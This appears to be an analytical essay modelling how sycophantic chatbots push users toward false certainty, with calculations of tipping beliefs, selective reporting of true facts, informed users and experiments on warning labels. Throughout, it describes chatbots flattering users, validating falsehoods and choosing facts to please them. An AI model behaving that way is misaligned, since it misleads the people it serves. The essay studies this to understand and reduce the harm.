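The applicable solution is x = 2/3. To get 12 steps ahead, the walk has to gain one step 12 times, so the chance is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. So even a completely honest chatbot will occasionally mislead a perfect reasoner through a run of unlucky evidence.

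Now let the chatbot be sycophantic with probability π, and let p be the user's current belief in the falsehood. He voices the falsehood with probability p, and the sycophantic reply then supports it. So:

chance that the next reply supports the falsehood = 0.4 × (1 − π) + π × p

If this chance is exactly one half, the expected movement in log-odds is zero. Solving for p gives the tipping belief:

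tipping belief = 0.4 + 0.1/π

Above the tipping belief, the chatbot's next reply is more likely to strengthen the user's belief in the falsehood than to weaken it. As that belief grows, the user voices the falsehood more often, and the chatbot supports it more often in return. Below the tipping belief, the same process favors the truth.

| Agreement rate, π | Tipping belief | Chance of ever passing 99% from an even start |
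|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | None | 3% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The figures in the last column come from the same random walk, except that the chance of each step depends on the user's current belief. They assume unlimited rounds, so the figures for conversations that stop after 100 rounds would be somewhat lower.

A single supporting reply raises an undecided user's belief in the remedy to 60%. This equals the tipping belief when π is 0.5 and exceeds it when π is 0.8. One early study in favor of the remedy can therefore determine which way the conversation tends to go, even if the chatbot reported it impartially.

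If the chatbot instead invents results without regard to the user, and its inventions favor each side equally often, each reply supports the falsehood with probability 0.45 at a π of 0.5. The user's chance of ever passing 99% confidence in the falsehood is then about 9%, compared with 31% for the sycophantic chatbot. The user has no tipping belief in this case, because the user's errors don't affect the next reply.

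When π is below 1/6, the formula gives a tipping belief above 100%, so there is no tipping point. Even a user who always voices the falsehood then hears support for it less than half the time, and he can reach 99% belief in it only through a chance run of supporting replies. Such runs are still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At a π of 0.1, a nearly certain user hears support in 46% of replies instead of 40%, so his belief drifts back toward the truth more slowly. This is why the simulations produced extra spirals at 0.1, even though those users would return to the truth if the conversation went on long enough.

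Economists found the same threshold long before chatbots, in a model of a person who misleads himself. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, studied confirmatory bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. Their agent receives honest signals that point to the truth with probability θ. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis he currently favors, he misreads it as support with probability q. They proved that he can become permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis, even after infinitely many signals, if:

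q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

With θ at 0.6, as in Chandra and colleagues' settings, the threshold is again 1/6. The thresholds match because the two processes are nearly the same once the user is close to certain. A biased reader perceives support for the falsehood with probability 0.4 + 0.6q, and a user with a sycophantic chatbot receives it with probability 0.4 + 0.6π. Rabin and Schrag calculated that an agent who misreads half of the contrary signals ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis 34% of the time, close to the 31% for a user whose chatbot has a π of 0.5. An observer therefore can't tell from a person's confidence alone whether the chatbot slanted the evidence or the person misread it.

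### Skeptics and doubts

The result depends heavily on the user starting at 50%. If π is 0.8 and he starts at about 12% instead, then on the same calculation his chance of ever passing 99% falls from 44% to about 0.2%, barely above the 0.1% for an impartial chatbot. It falls because he usually says that the remedy doesn't work, and the chatbot agrees with him. In this model, sycophancy tends to reinforce the user's initial leaning, whether toward the falsehood or away from it.

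In Brooks's conversation, by contrast, ChatGPT argued against his doubts and continued to support the theory. If a chatbot supports one claim regardless of what the user says, the chance of a supporting reply is 0.4 + 0.6π for every user, and any π above 1/6 pushes them all toward the falsehood. At a π of 0.8, the user who began at 12% would pass 99% after about 22 replies on average. Chandra and colleagues' sycophant is milder because it also validates second thoughts. Their model is therefore better at explaining how a conversation strengthens an idea the user already finds plausible than how it overcomes disbelief.

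The naive user can spiral without any tendency to jump to conclusions or discount contrary evidence. Misplaced trust is enough, because he never suspects the chatbot and treats its flattery as real evidence. One could fairly object that such a user is not an "ideal" reasoner, but this doesn't change the main result. An informed user, who allows for flattery, can still spiral, though less often.

### A chatbot that says only true things

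Companies work hard to stop chatbots from inventing facts, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a factual sycophant. This chatbot must report one of the two results it found, but when it is being sycophantic, it chooses the one that suits the user. If neither does, it has to report an unwelcome result.

The factual sycophant caused fewer catastrophic spirals than the sycophant that invents results, and it was less harmful overall than the chatbot that invents results at random. But the rate of catastrophic spirals rose with π, and was significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1. Although the factual sycophant never said anything false, it misled the user because he treated a selected study as a random one.

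The tipping-belief calculation extends to this case. Let k be the number of results the chatbot can choose from. If the user says that the remedy works, the chatbot can support him unless all k results are unfavorable, which happens with probability 0.6ᵏ. If he says that it doesn't work, he receives a favorable result only when all k are favorable, with probability 0.4ᵏ. So:

chance that the next reply supports the falsehood = 0.4 × (1 − π) + π × [p × (1 − 0.6ᵏ) + (1 − p) × 0.4ᵏ]

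With two results, as in the published simulations, a sycophantic chatbot can support a user who voices the falsehood in 64% of its replies, compared with 100% for a chatbot that invents results. The tipping belief is then 0.5 + 0.208/π, which is below 100% only if π is above about 0.42. With five results, the chatbot can support him 92% of the time, and the tipping belief is below 100% if π is above about 0.19. The chances in the table again assume that the user starts at even odds and that the number of rounds is unlimited.

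| Agreement rate, π | Tipping belief, two facts | Chance of passing 99%, two facts | Tipping belief, five facts | Chance of passing 99%, five facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 1.3% | None | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | None | 2% | 98% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 6% | 65% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 76% | 12% | 56% | 35% |
| 1 | 71% | 15% | 54% | 40% |

For any number of results, the lowest π that gives a tipping belief is:

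minimum π = 0.1 ÷ (0.6 − 0.6ᵏ)

With a single result, the chatbot has nothing to choose from, so no value of π is high enough to mislead the user. With ten results, the minimum π is 0.168, almost the same as the 1/6 for a chatbot that invents freely. A chatbot with enough true facts to select from can therefore mislead a user almost as easily as one that fabricates them.

Factual accuracy may protect users less than the published simulations suggest, because the chatbot in those simulations had only two facts to choose from. A chatbot that searches the web may find dozens of studies on a popular remedy and quote one. When π is 0.5, making the chatbot select from two facts instead of inventing them cuts the chance of a catastrophic spiral from 31% to 6%, but with five facts the chance falls only to 24%. The obvious solution is to report the whole sample, because a user who hears that two of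 five studies were favorable gets the same information from a sycophant as from an impartial source.

The calculation also assumes that every fact is equally strong evidence and that each round brings new facts. Many questions don't fit these assumptions. A mathematical claim may have a counterexample, and a user who learns of it will reject the claim no matter how many minor true facts favor it. Selection should be most dangerous where the evidence is plentiful, weak and mixed, as it is for many health claims and for speculation about other people's motives.

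A later model treats selection as the harder problem. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, follow the user's log-odds as a quantity, H, that changes continuously, with positive values for the delusional view and negative ones for the objective view. The sources that the chatbot cites add a further push:

push from cited sources = −k × μ

Here k is the importance the user gives to the sources, and μ is how authentic they are on average. For a chatbot that invents things, μ is a fixed number, and raising it moves the user back toward the truth. For a factual sycophant, Ghosh and colleagues set μ in proportion to −H, so the sources' influence has the same sign as the user's current belief and grows with it. Trust in the sources then strengthens the delusion. They conclude that better sources can counter the inventing chatbot, but that the factual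 sycophant remains a more pressing problem because the user also has to check how it selects its sources.

Their conclusion follows largely from how they set up the comparison. In their main example, the inventing chatbot cites sources that always pull toward the truth, while the factual sycophant has an unlimited supply of facts for every degree of conviction. This supply is even more generous than in the five-fact case above. The model does show clearly why a rule against false statements can fail, since the chatbot can still choose which true statements to make. But it does not establish that selection misleads a naive user more than fabrication does. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, fabrication misled naive users more.

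### Unchanged on average, more certain one by one

Sycophancy can also make people more certain without changing their average belief. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove this for a slightly different chatbot, which generates its evidence as if the user's hypothesis were true. If the user says that the remedy works, the chatbot generates results as if it did, so three in five are favorable, whereas Chandra and colleagues' sycophant would always supply a favorable one.

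The proof takes only a few lines. Write p(h) for the user's belief in a hypothesis h. He names a hypothesis at random in proportion to his beliefs, and the chatbot draws a piece of data, d, from the named hypothesis. Averaged over the hypotheses he might name, the probability that he receives d is:

p(d) = sum over all hypotheses of p(d | h) × p(h)

This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, by which he calculates his new belief:

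new belief in h = p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)

The average new belief is the sum, over every possible d, of the new belief given d times the probability of receiving d. The two p(d) terms cancel, leaving p(h) times the sum of p(d | h) over all possible d. That sum is 1, so the average new belief is p(h), the same as before. The same argument applies to every later round, so a large group of users moves no closer to the truth on average, however long they talk. If the chatbot were unbiased, the evidence would instead gradually single out the hypothesis that best matches the world.

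The remedy example shows how the average belief can stay the same while every user's belief changes. A user who is 60% sure that the remedy works will say so 60% of the time. His chance of receiving a favorable result is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A favorable result raises his belief to 69.2%, and an unfavorable one lowers it to 50%. The average is 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50%, which is still 60%.

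These movements do not cancel out over the many rounds of one conversation. Batista and Griffiths argue that a user who keeps receiving data drawn from his own hypothesis must become increasingly certain of it, for the same reason that honest data would make him certain of the truth. He chose that hypothesis before the chatbot supplied any evidence, so his added certainty does not come from any new information about the world.

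Their two arguments seem to describe different users. In the proof about averages, the user may name a new hypothesis each round, while in the argument about individuals he keeps to one. A 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob reconciles them. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021), a paper on statistical inference rather than chatbots, explains the theorem. Suppose someone repeatedly draws new data from his own current predictions and updates on them as if they were real. Any sequence of data is then as probable as if he had picked one hypothesis at random at the start, in proportion to his beliefs, and drawn all the data from it. So his beliefs settle on a single answer, and across many repetitions the answers are distributed as his starting beliefs were.

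Fong and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown quantity whose true value is 2. They estimated it at 1.84 from ten real measurements. They then generated 1,000 more measurements from the model's own predictions, updating the model after each one, and repeated this simulation many times. Each run settled on a different value, and the spread of these values matched the uncertainty left after the ten real measurements. The generated data removed the uncertainty within each run without adding any information about the true value.

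This means that if a thousand users all start out 60% confident that the remedy works, about 600 end up certain that it does and about 400 certain that it doesn't. The average belief is still 60%, so an experiment that compared only the averages before and after would find no effect, even though every participant had become certain. Researchers also have to measure each person's confidence, as Batista and Griffiths did when they tested the idea on people.

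The exact balance depends on the chatbot sometimes producing unwelcome data. Chandra and colleagues' sycophant never does so at a π of 1, and with their settings it increases the lead of whichever opinion the user already favors. A user who starts with 60% belief in the falsehood then becomes certain of it about 74% of the time instead of 60%. One who starts at 12% becomes certain of it less than 0.1% of the time instead of 12%. A chatbot that agrees less consistently can therefore be more dangerous to a skeptic, because the occasional result against his view is no better founded than the results supporting it, and he treats both as evidence.

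## Does it help if the user knows the chatbot may be flattering?

The naive user goes wrong because he assumes every reply is impartial, so warning him might help. To test this, Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may flatter him but not how often. He becomes certain of a falsehood far less often than the naive user, though he still sometimes does. Real people who are warned trust a chatbot somewhat less, but it is unclear whether the chatbot influences them any less.

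### Who models whom

Chandra and colleagues arrange chatbots and users in a hierarchy, in which each level reasons about the one below.

- Level 0 is the impartial chatbot, which does not reason about the user at all.
- Level 1 is the naive user, who assumes he is talking to the impartial chatbot.
- Level 2 is the sycophantic chatbot, which chooses replies that will please a naive user.
- Level 3 is the informed user, who knows how the sycophantic chatbot works but not its agreement rate, π.

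The informed user starts by treating every π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, he revises both his belief about the fact and his estimate of π. This gives him an advantage, because the chatbot still behaves as if he were naive. A more strategic chatbot might contradict him occasionally to seem impartial, but the model does not include one.

Suppose he is undecided about the herbal remedy, says it works, and hears a favorable result. The chance of that reply is 0.6 + 0.4π if the remedy works and 0.4 + 0.6π if it doesn't. Averaged over all values of π, these chances are 0.8 and 0.7. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.14 instead of 1.5, and his belief rises to 53% instead of 60%. He also raises his estimate of π from 0.50 to 0.56, because flattery makes agreement more likely.

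If the chatbot contradicts him instead, he knows the reply was impartial, since a flattering reply never contradicts him. He gives it the full weight of 1.5, so his belief falls to 40% and his estimate of π falls to 0.33.

Now suppose he keeps saying that the remedy works and the chatbot agrees every time. After n replies, his odds are:

odds = 1.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − 0.4ⁿ⁺¹)

| Agreeing replies in a row | Naive user's belief | Informed user's belief | Informed user's estimate of π |
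|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 60% | 53% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 88% | 59% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 98.3% | 59.9% | 0.82 |

These figures follow from the published settings but are not Chandra and colleagues' own. The odds never exceed 1.5, so an informed user who starts out undecided can never become more than 60% confident, even if the chatbot always agrees.

### Why informed users still spiral

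To become certain of the falsehood, the informed user must also hear evidence for it just after voicing the truth. Such a reply is honest, but its evidence happens to be misleading. He counts it in full as evidence, and it also persuades him that the chatbot is impartial, so he gives later flattery more weight. By the same calculation, m such contradictions can raise his odds to at most 1.5²ᵐ⁺¹, so he needs at least six to pass 99%. Six alone would take him to 92%, and repeated agreement could then take him past 99%.

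In the simulations, informed users spiraled much less often than naive users at every π. But their rate of catastrophic spirals was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and it declined from 0.6 upward.

This rise and fall makes sense if moderate flattery is the hardest to recognize. If π is 1/3, a chatbot supports a false claim 60% of the time when the user voices it. An impartial chatbot would support a true claim exactly as often, so a user who keeps repeating his opinion cannot tell whether he is wrong and being flattered or right and hearing impartial answers. If π is 0.8, a user who voices the truth hears a contradiction only 8% of the time, so six contradictions are unlikely. If π is 1, he never hears one, so he cannot spiral.

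Chandra and colleagues cite measurements by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that put π at roughly 50% to 70% for leading models of the time. If that is right, those models were close to the point where more flattery starts to protect an informed user. But he gains little else, because when π is high he learns to ignore the chatbot, so he doesn't find out whether the remedy works and his confidence in it stays near 50%.

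A factual sycophant is harder to detect. When it has two results to choose from, it can support a user's false claim at most 64% of the time, which is close to the 60% of the time that an impartial chatbot would support a true one. Even at a π of 1, it sometimes has to contradict the user, which makes it look honest. Among informed users, the rate of catastrophic spirals was significantly above the baseline from a π of 0.2 and rose with π. The factual sycophant misled these users more often than the chatbots that invent results did, but the reverse was true for naive users.

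In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation of the inventing sycophant with 50 rounds. At a π of 0.8, 44.5% of naive users finished at least 99% sure of the falsehood, while the figure for informed users stayed below 0.2% at every π. Each setting had at most 1,500 conversations with informed users, so 0.2% is three conversations or fewer. These samples are too small to detect small increases like those Chandra and colleagues found with 10,000 conversations.

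Konigsberg also had each user talk to a friend for ten rounds afterwards. At a π of 0.8, the friend of an informed user finished 9.4 percentage points less confident of the truth than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. For the friend of a naive user, the gap was 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but pass on nearly as much bias as naive users. The numbers also fit a less alarming explanation, which is that informed users learn nothing from the chatbot and so have no information to pass on. Their friends stay near 50%, whereas an impartial chatbot would have helped both user and friend. The naive users' friends have a similar average because some hear confident truths and others hear confident falsehoods.

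### The prosecutor and the judge

A chatbot can mislead even someone who knows its strategy. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In the economists' main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so without an investigation the judge would acquit everyone.

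The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must report its result truthfully. He designs a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works and correctly infers that a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. The judge therefore convicts all 60 flagged defendants, although only 30 are guilty.

The prosecutor brings the judge's belief in guilt exactly to the threshold for conviction for as many defendants as possible, but he does not raise the judge's average belief. If the judge puts the chance of guilt at 50% for sixty defendants and 0% for the other forty, the average is still 30%.

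The prosecutor's strategy depends on that threshold being low. If the judge convicted only at 99%, the test could flag only about 0.3 innocent defendants for every 30 guilty ones, and convictions would rise from 30 to 30.3. A catastrophic spiral also requires 99% confidence, so this kind of persuasion cannot explain spiral rates anywhere near those of naive users. The comparison is also loose because the prosecutor aims for a particular verdict, while the sycophantic chatbot validates whichever view the user expresses.

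### The 1-in-99 limit

The same reasoning limits how often any source can make a well-informed Bayesian certain of a falsehood. Suppose the user starts at even odds and has a correct model of the source, including how it reacts to what he says. Take every possible conversation that ends when he first reaches 99% belief in the false claim. By Bayes' rule, each of these is at least 99 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the claim were true, their probabilities could add up to at most 1. As it is false, they add up to at most 1/99:

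chance of ever reaching 99% in a falsehood ≤ 1/99, or about 1%

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved a general form of this inequality in 1939, and the statistician Richard Royall later used the same bound to study how often evidence is strongly misleading. The bound holds however long the conversation lasts and whatever strategy the source uses. The 0.8% chance with an impartial chatbot is just under the limit because the twelfth net step takes the user's confidence slightly past 99%, to odds of 130 to 1.

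For other starting beliefs, the limit is the prior odds of the falsehood divided by 99, so someone who is already 90% sure of it can reach 99% up to 9% of the time. A lower threshold also raises the limit. An undecided user can reach 80% belief in a falsehood up to a quarter of the time, and people act on beliefs much weaker than 99%.

The informed user does not know π, and his model is correct only if all values of π are equally common. The limit therefore applies only to his average rate of catastrophic spirals across all those values, which cannot exceed 1/99. His rate can be higher at some values. The values from 0.1 to 0.5 make up 40% of the range, so his average rate there cannot exceed about 2.5%. If he knew π exactly, the 1/99 limit would hold at every value.

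The naive user therefore reaches 44% at a π of 0.8 only because his model of the chatbot is wrong. Chandra and colleagues call both users ideal Bayesians, but they report large rates only for the naive user, and only small increases for users who allow for flattery.

They reply that small increases matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The arithmetic is correct, but a simulated rate is not an estimate for real users. By the same arithmetic, an impartial chatbot would mislead nearly eight million of a billion naive users, so only the increase above that baseline can be attributed to sycophancy.

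### The right rule with the wrong model

In economics, a misspecified Bayesian is someone who applies Bayes' rule to a false model of how his evidence is produced. The naive user is an extreme case because he assigns flattery zero probability, so he can never learn that it occurs. If π is 0.8, the chatbot supports him 88% of the time when he voices the falsehood, while an impartial source would do so at most 60% of the time. A user who assigned flattery even a small probability would eventually notice the difference.

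*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that the requirements for being this kind of Bayesian are weak. Under a correct model, a person's average later belief must equal his prior, as the judge's does, but under a wrong model the prior need only be a mixture of the average later belief and some other belief. A user who starts at 50% and averages 90% afterwards meets this condition, since 50% is halfway between 90% and 10%. When there are finitely many possibilities and the person rules none out, the condition excludes almost nothing.

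Many ways of updating that look irrational are indistinguishable from Bayes' rule applied with a suitable false model. A user who counts fifty reassurances from one chatbot as fifty independent pieces of evidence could be weighing evidence badly, or could be reasoning perfectly from a false belief that the replies are independent. This makes it less surprising that a Bayesian can spiral. Chandra and colleagues' more useful result is that a false belief as ordinary as trusting the chatbot to be impartial is enough to cause a spiral.

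### What people do when they notice

Real users who become suspicious do not necessarily behave like the informed user. Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks eventually suspected his chatbot of flattery but kept spiraling. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

Many people do not notice that a chatbot is flattering them. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs, once with a chatbot that validated their misconceptions and once with one that corrected them. The students did much worse with the validating chatbot, but 17 of the 24 did not notice how agreeable it was. Some noticed that the replies differed but blamed their own questions. One student wondered whether the validation was due to "the way I prompted".

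People seem to detect praise more readily than agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either adopted the user's view or stayed balanced, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants rated the agreeing chatbot as less authentic than the balanced one when the tone was complimentary (3.55 versus 4.03 out of 7), but more authentic when the tone was neutral (4.09 versus 3.71). One man in the neutral group noticed the agreement but attributed it to having made "good points".

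When a chatbot agrees with an informed user, he may be right or it may be flattering him. He resolves this ambiguity by comparing the chatbot's rate of agreement with that of an impartial chatbot. Sun and Wang's participants had no such rates to compare and seem to have relied on tone. A company could therefore make its chatbot more persuasive by removing the compliments but keeping the agreement.

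Users trust a chatbot less when it is blatantly sycophantic. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version that agreed with whatever they answered. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to use it on the other two. In the standard group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the other group.

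Sixteen of those 29 never learned the correct answers, and 15 of the 16 said the chatbot was unreliable or inaccurate. The chatbot only repeated each person's own first answer, so people who appeared to follow it despite their distrust were keeping that answer, which is reasonable for someone who has learned nothing new.

Other people notice manipulation and do not mind it. One user described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users about pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Chandra and colleagues, summarizing this and the three studies above, report that some people who detect sycophancy become skeptical, while others consider it valid or even desirable.

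### Do warning labels work?

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a warning. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second group's added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third group's also said that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. A fourth group saw no banner.

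The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues interpret this as a gap between how people see the chatbot and how much it influences them. Flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which the warnings did not reduce. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that they are affected themselves. Chandra and colleagues' model includes neither process, and its informed user automatically gives less weight to agreement from a chatbot he distrusts.

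A simpler explanation also fits the data. The warnings reduced trust only slightly, so even if people discounted the advice in proportion, the effect on their judgments could have been too small to detect. For the two sycophancy warnings, the margins of error include a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's sense of being in the right, larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment therefore rules out only a large benefit from a banner.

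## What changes when the user weighs evidence unevenly?

Chandra and colleagues give their simulated user a wrong idea of the chatbot but no fault in how he handles evidence. Many people do have such faults, and theories of delusion describe several. Adding these biases to the conversation model one at a time shows which of them do harm by themselves and which need an agreeable chatbot. The calculations below use Chandra and colleagues' settings but are not theirs. The user is naive, the herbal remedy still does not work, and p is his current belief that it does. The chance that the next reply supports this falsehood is:

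u = π × p + 0.4 × (1 − π)

### Discounting contrary evidence

Suppose the user leans toward the falsehood and gives contrary replies only d times their proper weight. If an ordinary reply counts as one step, his log-odds rise by 1 with probability u and fall by d with probability 1 − u. On average his belief grows if u is larger than d × (1 − u), or:

d < u ÷ (1 − u)

With an impartial chatbot, u is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.67. A user who gives contrary evidence less than two-thirds of its proper weight therefore tends to become more confident in a false belief, even if the chatbot is completely honest. An agreeable chatbot raises the threshold, so a milder bias can have the same effect.

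| Agreement rate, π | Threshold for d at 60% belief | Threshold for d near certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.33 |

Where the threshold is above 1, even an even-handed user tends to move further into the falsehood, because he has passed the tipping belief.

The chatbot's agreement and the user's bias can substitute for each other, and together they can produce a tipping belief when neither would alone. An even-handed user has no tipping belief with a chatbot whose π is 0.1, and a user with a d of 0.8 has none with an impartial chatbot. But a user with a d of 0.8 who talks to a chatbot with a π of 0.1 has a tipping belief of about 84%.

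If d is 0.5 and the chatbot is impartial, a biased user who starts undecided has about a 22% chance of ever passing 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with 0.8% for an even-handed user. An even-handed user who reaches 99% through bad luck will eventually return to 50% if he keeps talking to the chatbot, but the biased user has only about a 1% chance of ever doing so.

These figures are for a user who favors whichever answer he currently finds more likely, so the bias also protects skeptics. A user who starts at 12% discounts the evidence for the remedy, so his chance of being misled by an impartial chatbot falls from about 0.1% to 0.01%.

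People can also favor a claim because they want it to be true. Such a user discounts unwelcome evidence whatever he currently believes. With a d of 0.5, his confidence in the claim is certain to pass 99% eventually, even if he starts out skeptical. If he starts at even odds, this takes a little under 120 honest replies on average.

### Overweighting every reply

A user who gives every reply double weight multiplies or divides his odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5. He then goes from 50% to above 99% once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by 6, rather than 12. With an impartial chatbot, his chance of ever reaching that level is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%.

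The tipping belief stays the same, because the extra weight applies equally in both directions, but the user crosses it more easily. When π is 0.2, the tipping belief is 90%, and an undecided user passes it after a net lead of three supporting replies instead of six.

A user who overreacts to evidence makes only temporary errors with an impartial chatbot, since most of the evidence favors the truth and he overreacts to that too. An agreeable chatbot removes this safeguard, because once he is past the tipping belief, most of its replies confirm what he thinks, and overreacting to them makes him certain sooner.

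### Voicing only the favored view

Chandra and colleagues' user voices both views in proportion to his belief, but many people would simply state the one they find more likely. A user who does this always voices the falsehood once his belief in it passes 50%, so the chance of a supporting reply becomes:

u = 0.4 + 0.6π

This is more than one half whenever π is above 1/6, so the chatbot reinforces any lean toward the falsehood. At a π of 0.2, a user who is 60% sure of the falsehood tends to drift back toward the truth if he voices both views in proportion to his confidence in each, but away from the truth if he voices only the view he favors.

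The rule has the opposite effect on a skeptic. He never mentions the falsehood, so the chatbot never flatters him by supporting it. At a π of 0.8, a user who starts with 12% belief in the falsehood has about a 0.2% chance of being misled if he voices both views. The chance falls to a few in a million if he never voices the false one.

However, people don't always talk about what they find most likely. Someone may open a chat about an exciting idea that he thinks is probably wrong, and keep returning to it because it is the reason for the chat. His skepticism protects him only if he expresses it. If he argues only for the idea, a sycophantic chatbot supports it as often as it would for a firm believer.

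### Counting one's own words as evidence

A chatbot may restate the user's idea before it adds anything, and the restatement can sound like a second opinion. Suppose that each reply reports a study and also repeats the opinion the user has just voiced, and that he gives the repetition w times the weight of a study. With impartial reporting, his average movement toward the falsehood in each round is:

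(0.4 − 0.6) + w × [p − (1 − p)]

The first part comes from the studies and the second from his own words. Setting the total to zero gives:

tipping belief = 0.5 + 0.1/w

If the user counts the repetition as a full study (w = 1), the tipping belief is 60%, even though the chatbot selects and reports the evidence honestly. At a w of 0.5 it is 70%, and at 0.2 or below there is no tipping belief. A little agreement adds to the bias here too. With a w of 0.2 and a π of 0.1, neither of which produces a tipping belief alone, the tipping belief is 80%.

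Treating one's own behavior as information has some precedent. In the card-game simulation by Adams and colleagues, the agent draws conclusions about the advisor from its own decision to trust or distrust him. The model also reproduces a known effect in which healthy people come to prefer an option after choosing it.

A user's idea can also return to him in a form he has no reason to recognize. Batista and Griffiths describe a chatbot that generates examples to fit the user's hypothesis. They stress that this distorts his beliefs even if he has no tendency to seek confirmation. A user who counts a plain restatement as evidence could correct himself by rereading the chat, but one who receives invented examples would have to check them outside it.

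### Which biases need an agreeable chatbot?

The next table gives an undecided user's chance of ever passing 99% confidence in the falsehood, with unlimited rounds.

| User | Impartial chatbot | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.8% | 3% | 31% |
| Gives every reply double weight | 9% | 14% | 35% |
| Gives contrary evidence half weight | 22% | 27% | 40% |
| Voices only the favored view | 0.8% | 5% | 38% |
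| Counts his own repeated opinion as a study | 32% | 35% | 44% |

The voicing rule is the only one that is harmless when the chatbot is impartial, because an impartial chatbot reports the same evidence whatever the user says. Discounting and overweighting evidence mislead people whatever source they use, even a library. Counting one's own words as evidence misleads a user only if the chatbot repeats those words, but it can do so even if the chatbot doesn't slant the evidence.

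The sizes of the biases are arbitrary, so the table can't show which bias is most dangerous. It does show that all of them except the voicing rule multiply the risk most when the chatbot is honest. Halving the weight of contrary evidence raises the risk about 28-fold with an impartial chatbot, but only from 31% to 40% at a π of 0.5, where many unbiased users already go wrong. If real chatbots are that sycophantic, it would not be surprising to find few unusual reasoners among the reported cases. None of these biases can push the risk above one half for an undecided user, because each favors whichever side he comes to lean toward, true or false, but that limit doesn't apply to a user who wants the falsehood to be true.

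### Models that vary the user and the chatbot together

Ghosh and colleagues included the user's own inclination in their continuous model. He drifts toward the delusional view at a rate r₁ and toward the objective view at a rate r₂. Without a chatbot, his belief in the delusional view settles at r₁ ÷ (r₁ + r₂), or 60% if the rates are 0.6 and 0.4. The conversation adds feedback, whose strength is the chatbot's tendency to echo him multiplied by his liking for flattery. Solving their equation with a feedback strength of 2.5 (a value from one of their examples) and no cited sources gives a final belief of about 95% for an undecided user with the same rates.

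The model multiplies the user's tendency by the chatbot's, so there is no feedback if the user is indifferent to flattery, however much the chatbot echoes him. Discounting contrary evidence, by contrast, does harm even if the chatbot never agrees with him. The user's inclination in this model is also a pull toward one answer rather than a way of weighing evidence, so it does not correspond to d.

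*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), a sequel, connects 1,000 such users in a social network. The main simulations give all the ordinary users the same inclination and feedback strength, and vary how many well-connected people learn the truth and how quickly they do so. The results therefore show more about the influence of a user's contacts than about his own reasoning.

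Other researchers vary the user by having a language model play him. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which the users differed in their initial paranoia and the chatbots had six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with a worker whose team had not invited him to lunch. GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot, and another copy of it rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. The user's paranoia predicted the paranoia in the chatbot's next message with a coefficient of 0.45, and the chatbot's predicted the user's with a coefficient of 0.37. Because the same model played both parts and rated them, this feedback may partly reflect how GPT-4o-mini continues a paranoid dialogue.

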